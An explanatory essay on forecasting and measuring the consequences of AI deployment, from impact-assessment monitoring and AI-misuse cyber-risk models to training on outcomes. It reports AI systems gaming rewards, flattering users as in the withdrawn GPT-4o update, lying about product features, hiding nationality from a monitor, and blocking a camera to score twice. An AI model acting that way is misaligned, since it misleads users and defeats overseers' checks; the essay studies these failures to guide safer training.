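Like forecasts of heart attacks, predictions of impacts can fail because people act on them. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* checked forecasts from two health assessments, one in Scotland and one in Wales, and acknowledges that measures to soften the lockdowns will have changed the outcomes. It tested only whether each effect went in the predicted direction, not how large it was, which is a weak test when a decision depends on the size of the effect.

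An AI provider could make its forecasts much easier to audit by stating them as numbers. "Between 1.8% and 2.1% of advice-seekers will regret a decision within a year of release" can be tested and makes clear which data to collect, whereas no result could contradict "The new version may affect users' decisions." Culhane disagrees that every forecast should be a number, because American law required environmental impact statements in order to make agencies think and to expose their plans to criticism, and a sensible verbal forecast can do both. That is fair for a public debate, but a provider that wants to learn from its mistakes needs forecasts that can be proved wrong.

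### Monitoring and changing course

Because predictions are unreliable, environmental agencies are supposed to measure what happens after a project is approved. In adaptive management, the operator also changes the project in response to the results. Monitoring can limit damage only if there is an agreed response to what it finds. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that adaptive management requires strong management frameworks, well-targeted monitoring and effective responses.

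The advice provider could survey 20,000 people each month about decisions they made a year earlier. It might commit to investigating if regret reaches 2.2%, and to restoring the old version if regret reaches 2.4% and is clearly higher than in the holdout group. Setting these thresholds before release matters because afterwards the provider will have customers, revenue and a reason to explain away bad results. The first response should be inexpensive because, even if the true rate stays at 2.0%, chance will push at least one of the twelve monthly results to 2.2% in about one year out of four.

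Delay is a more serious problem, so the provider should also set a threshold for a surrogate measure, such as how many people resign within a month. Adaptive management also works badly for irreversible harms, such as the end of a marriage, because restoring the old version doesn't undo them.

*Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* describes follow-up as rarely done and rarely done well, and gives missing legal requirements as one reason. Developers also have little incentive to do it, because they already have their permits, monitoring costs money, and a bad result can only cause them trouble. Culhane's team saw that agencies can't improve their next predictions if they don't know what their past projects did. Regulators could make permission to continue depend on the monitoring results, which would give developers a reason to produce them.

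### Multiplying along a causal chain

Nobody should wait to count the ransomware attacks that a new model makes possible before deciding whether to release it. For harms like this, an analyst can estimate each link in the causal chain and multiply the estimates, as engineers do for accidents at nuclear power stations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each of them,

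expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers complete each one 55% of the time. The attack succeeds 5.0% of the time (0.55⁵). If AI raises the rate for each step to 65%, the attack succeeds 11.6% of the time. With 100 groups each making 20 attempts a year and $200,000 of damage per success, annual harm rises from about $20 million to $46 million.

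The estimate for each step has to assume that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the others complete each step 10% of the time. Overall, 41% of attackers complete both steps. Multiplying the average success rate for each step, 50%, gives only 25%, because it ignores the fact that most attackers who reach the second step are skilled. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts for the chance of completing each step given success in the previous one.

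The researchers took their starting values from data on attacks that used little or no AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from these ranges and multiplied the values together, which produced a range for the total harm.

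This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five invented experts. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Gaps like this grow when estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The human experts expected AI to increase total harm far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as much.

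Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts made some visible errors, such as sometimes predicting less harm from a more capable AI. The AI of October 2025 increased the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting data had. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

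The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts' estimates of total harm differ tenfold, the breakdown shows whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the difficulty of one step, and a laboratory trial might settle the second question. The totals also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so a developer with working safeguards would have to estimate separately how many attackers get past them.

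### Consequences nobody can foresee

All of these methods cover effects only up to some point in time, and later effects may matter more. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), by the philosopher James Lenman, raises this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, out of compassion, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler.

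The example is extreme, but Lenman argues that the problem is general. Delaying a couple by a few minutes can change which child they conceive, and that child's life will change who else is born. The effects of an ordinary act therefore keep spreading for as long as there are people, and anyone can foresee only a tiny fraction of them. So if rightness depends on all the consequences, nobody has any idea which acts are right.

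The usual reply is that people should act on expected consequences. If the unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out, and people can choose based on the foreseeable ones. Lenman answers that not knowing which of two possibilities is more likely doesn't justify treating them as equally likely. Even if it did, Lenman argues, the remaining reason would be feeble, like choosing a landing site for D-Day because the alternative would break a dog's leg. This second answer is weaker than the first, because adding an unknown with an expected value of zero to both options doesn't change the expected difference between them, however large the unknown is. The foreseeable effects are also often much more serious than a dog's broken leg.

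Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply in only some cases. Helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping, and there is no reason to think one more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change population growth, which could have good or bad effects later.

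Some arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose an act does 1 unit of good now, and later does either 1,000 units of good, with probability p, or 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

If p is exactly 0.5, the immediate benefit determines the answer, which is 1. But the immediate benefit hardly matters if the evidence supports any value of p from 0.4 to 0.6, because the answer could then be anywhere from −199 to 201.

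One response is to act on a best guess for p, but a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. Another is to permit either choice when the range includes both signs, but this gives no guidance. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is a more hopeful reply to Lenman. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. This could narrow the range for p, but only as far as past patterns are a guide to the distant future. The difficulty also affects non-consequentialists, since almost every moral view gives some weight to what an act will cause.

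The distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness helps an evaluator choose a time horizon. The evaluator can safely leave out effects with no known direction, such as a change in which children are born because an answer delayed somebody's evening. Some effects, such as a generation losing the habit of deciding alone, could happen in a specific way. The evaluator should list these as unknown rather than treat them as zero, and look for early signs of them.

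The advice provider might therefore measure regret for one year in everyone it can reach, follow a smaller group for five, and compare regions that received the assistant early with those that received it late to estimate effects on people who don't use it. The rule for how far to trace effects also applies to time, so a longer follow-up is worth paying for only if it could still change a decision. If a large effect could be good or bad and no affordable study would show which, the provider has a reason to prefer the version it can most easily withdraw.

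## Using measured consequences to train a model

The provider of the advice assistant can use measured outcomes to decide which version to keep. It can also train on them, by rewarding the assistant whenever a user reports no regret a year later. Training on outcomes changes what the measurement means. A trial measures the effect of a version the provider has already built, while training tries many behaviours and strengthens whichever ones raise the reward, and some of those may not help anyone.

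Suppose a million people ask a model for advice, and 20,000 of them make a decision that turns out badly and report regretting it. After the model is trained, 15,000 report regret. At least three things could explain the drop.

| What the assistant learned to do | Decisions that turned out badly | Reported regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Give better advice | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Persuade people that their setbacks were for the best | 20,000 | 15,000 |
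| Annoy people with shaky plans until they leave and ignore the survey | 20,000 | 15,000 |

All three earn the same reward, and better advice may be the hardest to learn. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

A year is also too long to wait for each round of training, so developers often train on immediate ratings instead. These ratings are a surrogate for the later consequences, and they can mislead even when they aren't used for training.

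### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that the weight of each one shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

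The tests before release generally looked good too. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

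The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly repeated the signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to please people will look better on a test that measures how much they like it.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. It also describes what the model wrote rather than what happened to the people who read it.

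### When people prefer the worse advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants that measured some of the effects of sycophantic AI on people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take one side or the other.

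People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable model were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also described the two kinds of AI as objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Asking users to mark down biased answers would therefore probably not fix the ratings.

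These results don't show whether the agreeable model made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more apologetic, because the study had no neutral model. The study omitted one partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. According to its 2025 preprint, which has the same title, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who didn't want to apologise may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later made amends.

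These limits matter less for the result that is relevant to training. In the imagined disputes, outside readers thought the participant was wrong, but participants still gave higher ratings to the reply that said they were right. A provider that trained a model on those ratings would reward it for giving the wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 existing models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. A forum's verdict is a debatable standard for an assistant, and in a July 2026 exchange quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), the researchers agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge.

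### Asking for feedback after the result

One remedy is to let people see the result before they rate the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the result so that training doesn't have to wait for it. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, relies on the difference between two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user:

foresight value = E[U | the user's beliefs after the conversation]

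hindsight value = E[U | the predictions of a separate world model]

U is the user's utility, a score for how good the outcome is, and a world model predicts what will happen after an action. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if the world model's input excludes the conversation.

The main test was a simulated shop:

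1. A language model plays a customer and asks the shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see features that the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer compares the service with another chatbot's and picks the better one. The researchers use thousands of these choices to train the chatbot.

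Training on immediate feedback skips the third step.

The researchers score each outcome by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In one example from the paper, the customer needs an 8K television and would like the cheapest one.

| Purchase | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
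|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1, if this counts as unsuitable |
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,438 = 1 |
| None | | | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C. The rule is crude, since it treats any suitable television as better than none, however overpriced, but it doesn't depend on how the customer feels.

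Training a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered average utility to −0.71. Utility is below zero only when a customer buys an unsuitable product, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. Training with hindsight raised utility to 0.18, but satisfaction was only 0.41. A provider choosing between the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have picked the one that misled most of its customers.

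Liang and colleagues then tested a pair of chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product. Nobody spent their own money, and buyers learned the result within minutes. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. Still, the chatbot trained with hindsight did consistently better across the scenarios, by a large margin.

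### Whether an inaccurate world model does harm

Liang and colleagues argue that their method works even if the world model makes mistakes. The mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the predictions. That is correct, but the assistant can still learn to exploit a mistake by steering people towards whatever action the world model overrates.

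Suppose 80% of people who stay in their jobs are content a year later, compared with 70% of those who resign, but the world model wrongly predicts 90% for those who resign. Training will then teach the assistant to encourage resignation, even though the assistant has not changed any of the predictions. For every 100 people it persuades to resign, ten fewer will be content a year later than if they had stayed.

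The paper's mathematical result doesn't rule this out. The paper proves that an evaluator's choices come closer to the user's true interests as the hindsight covers a longer period. But the proof bounds the error from consequences that arrive after that period, not the error from false predictions within it.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that an imperfect world model can be much better than immediate feedback. When the researchers replaced the world model with a much smaller one, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures. The smaller model's result is still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But a world model for a shop only has to check a list of features, while one for the advice assistant would have to predict how a divorce turns out.

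Accurate hindsight can also be incomplete, because feedback limited to the chosen option can't penalise an assistant for hiding a better one. In another of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models, at $950 and $770, had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, but the customer learned only that the racks adjust, so they had no reason to complain.

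### Systems that change what people want

Even a real outcome, measured without error, can be a risky reward if it depends on what people want, because the system may learn to change what they want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this problem in content feeds in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them, so a recommender trained to maximise engagement over months has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones.

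To detect this, the researchers ask how much the user would have valued the same items if the recommender had not influenced them:

shift = value to the user as they are now − value to the user as they would have been

Training can reward a recommender for engagement and penalize it for shifting users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating what users would otherwise have wanted by predicting how their tastes would change if they saw randomly chosen items. For example, if someone now values a week of videos at 8 but would otherwise have valued them at 5, the shift is 3.

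In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' overall score, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender with the penalty.

These users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had measured how often harmful shifts occur in practice. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that a real feed can change people's habits, but not that it learned to do so as a strategy. A drawback of the penalty is that it would make a recommender less likely to help someone discover a love of chemistry. The equivalent danger for the advice assistant is that users come to want agreement, which is easier to supply than good advice.

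### Rewarding steps instead of results

The opposing approach is to keep later results out of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, reward each step according to whether an overseer thinks it will be useful. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, the two methods reward a step as follows:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

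MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person or a model, and can consider a step's likely effects any distance into the future. But it has to judge the step without seeing what the step led to. The system then has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward later, because later rewards don't count towards the earlier step. The system can still pursue long plans if the overseer understands and approves of each step.

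In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

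In the second, a model removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan using only its rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision.

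The third experiment used a simple game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in a neural-network version, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the decision, and its score became the approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back, and the researchers cite this as a warning against hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method.

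The warning is strongest when the outcome measure is faulty, as it was in the loan task, where discrimination earned a higher score. The simulated shop had a sounder measure. MONA also can't stop reward hacking within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where the model learns to flatter an overseer who likes flattery. The evidence is therefore stronger for hindsight when training on single answers with results that are easy to check, and for step approval when training agents that take many steps and could tamper with the measurement.

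A system trained with step approval won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because monitoring could still catch most problems, but they expected this to change as systems became more capable.

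Nobody has measured well how much performance drops when a learned overseer replaces a perfect one. Heath replaced the game's perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. The low figure probably reflects too little training, because Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, while the original had about a million.

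### Rules for a provider

The provider should keep at least one important outcome out of training. The separate tests in the MONA experiment and the utility score in the simulated shop both revealed failures that the training reward did not detect. OpenAI lacked a measure like this when it released its GPT-4o update. The held-out outcome should also come from a different source than the training data. A provider that trains on users' ratings could hold out employment records, since another survey might share the ratings' faults.

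A held-out outcome loses its value if the provider keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose the provider tests 20 versions on 82,000 advice-seekers each, and every version has a true regret rate of 2.0%. By chance, the best-scoring version will typically show a rate of about 1.9%, which looks like 900 fewer regrets per million people. The provider should test that version again on new people before believing the improvement.

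A provider that trains on user feedback should collect some of it after users know how things turned out. The hindsight study with human participants supports this, although only for shopping. For the advice assistant, a rating given three months after a user resigns would probably be more informative than one given at the end of the conversation.

When a trial shows that a behaviour improves outcomes, the provider can often reward the behaviour instead of the outcome. For example, if asking about debts reduces regret, the provider can reward the assistant for asking about debts. People can then judge whether the behaviour makes sense, as in MONA. The evidence for this approach is limited to small artificial tasks, and the provider will miss improvements that nobody understands. The provider also has to keep people involved, because automatically turning every trial result into a new reward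 would be training on outcomes again.

The provider should also check whether the assistant is changing what users want. It could ask both its users and a random group without the assistant how much they value being challenged, repeatedly over several months. The case for this check rests on simulations, so it is a precaution against a plausible problem.

Finally, testers' doubts should be able to delay a release even when the numbers look good. OpenAI adopted this rule after withdrawing its update. We can't tell from one incident how often such doubts are false alarms, but testing for sycophancy would have delayed OpenAI's update by only a few days.
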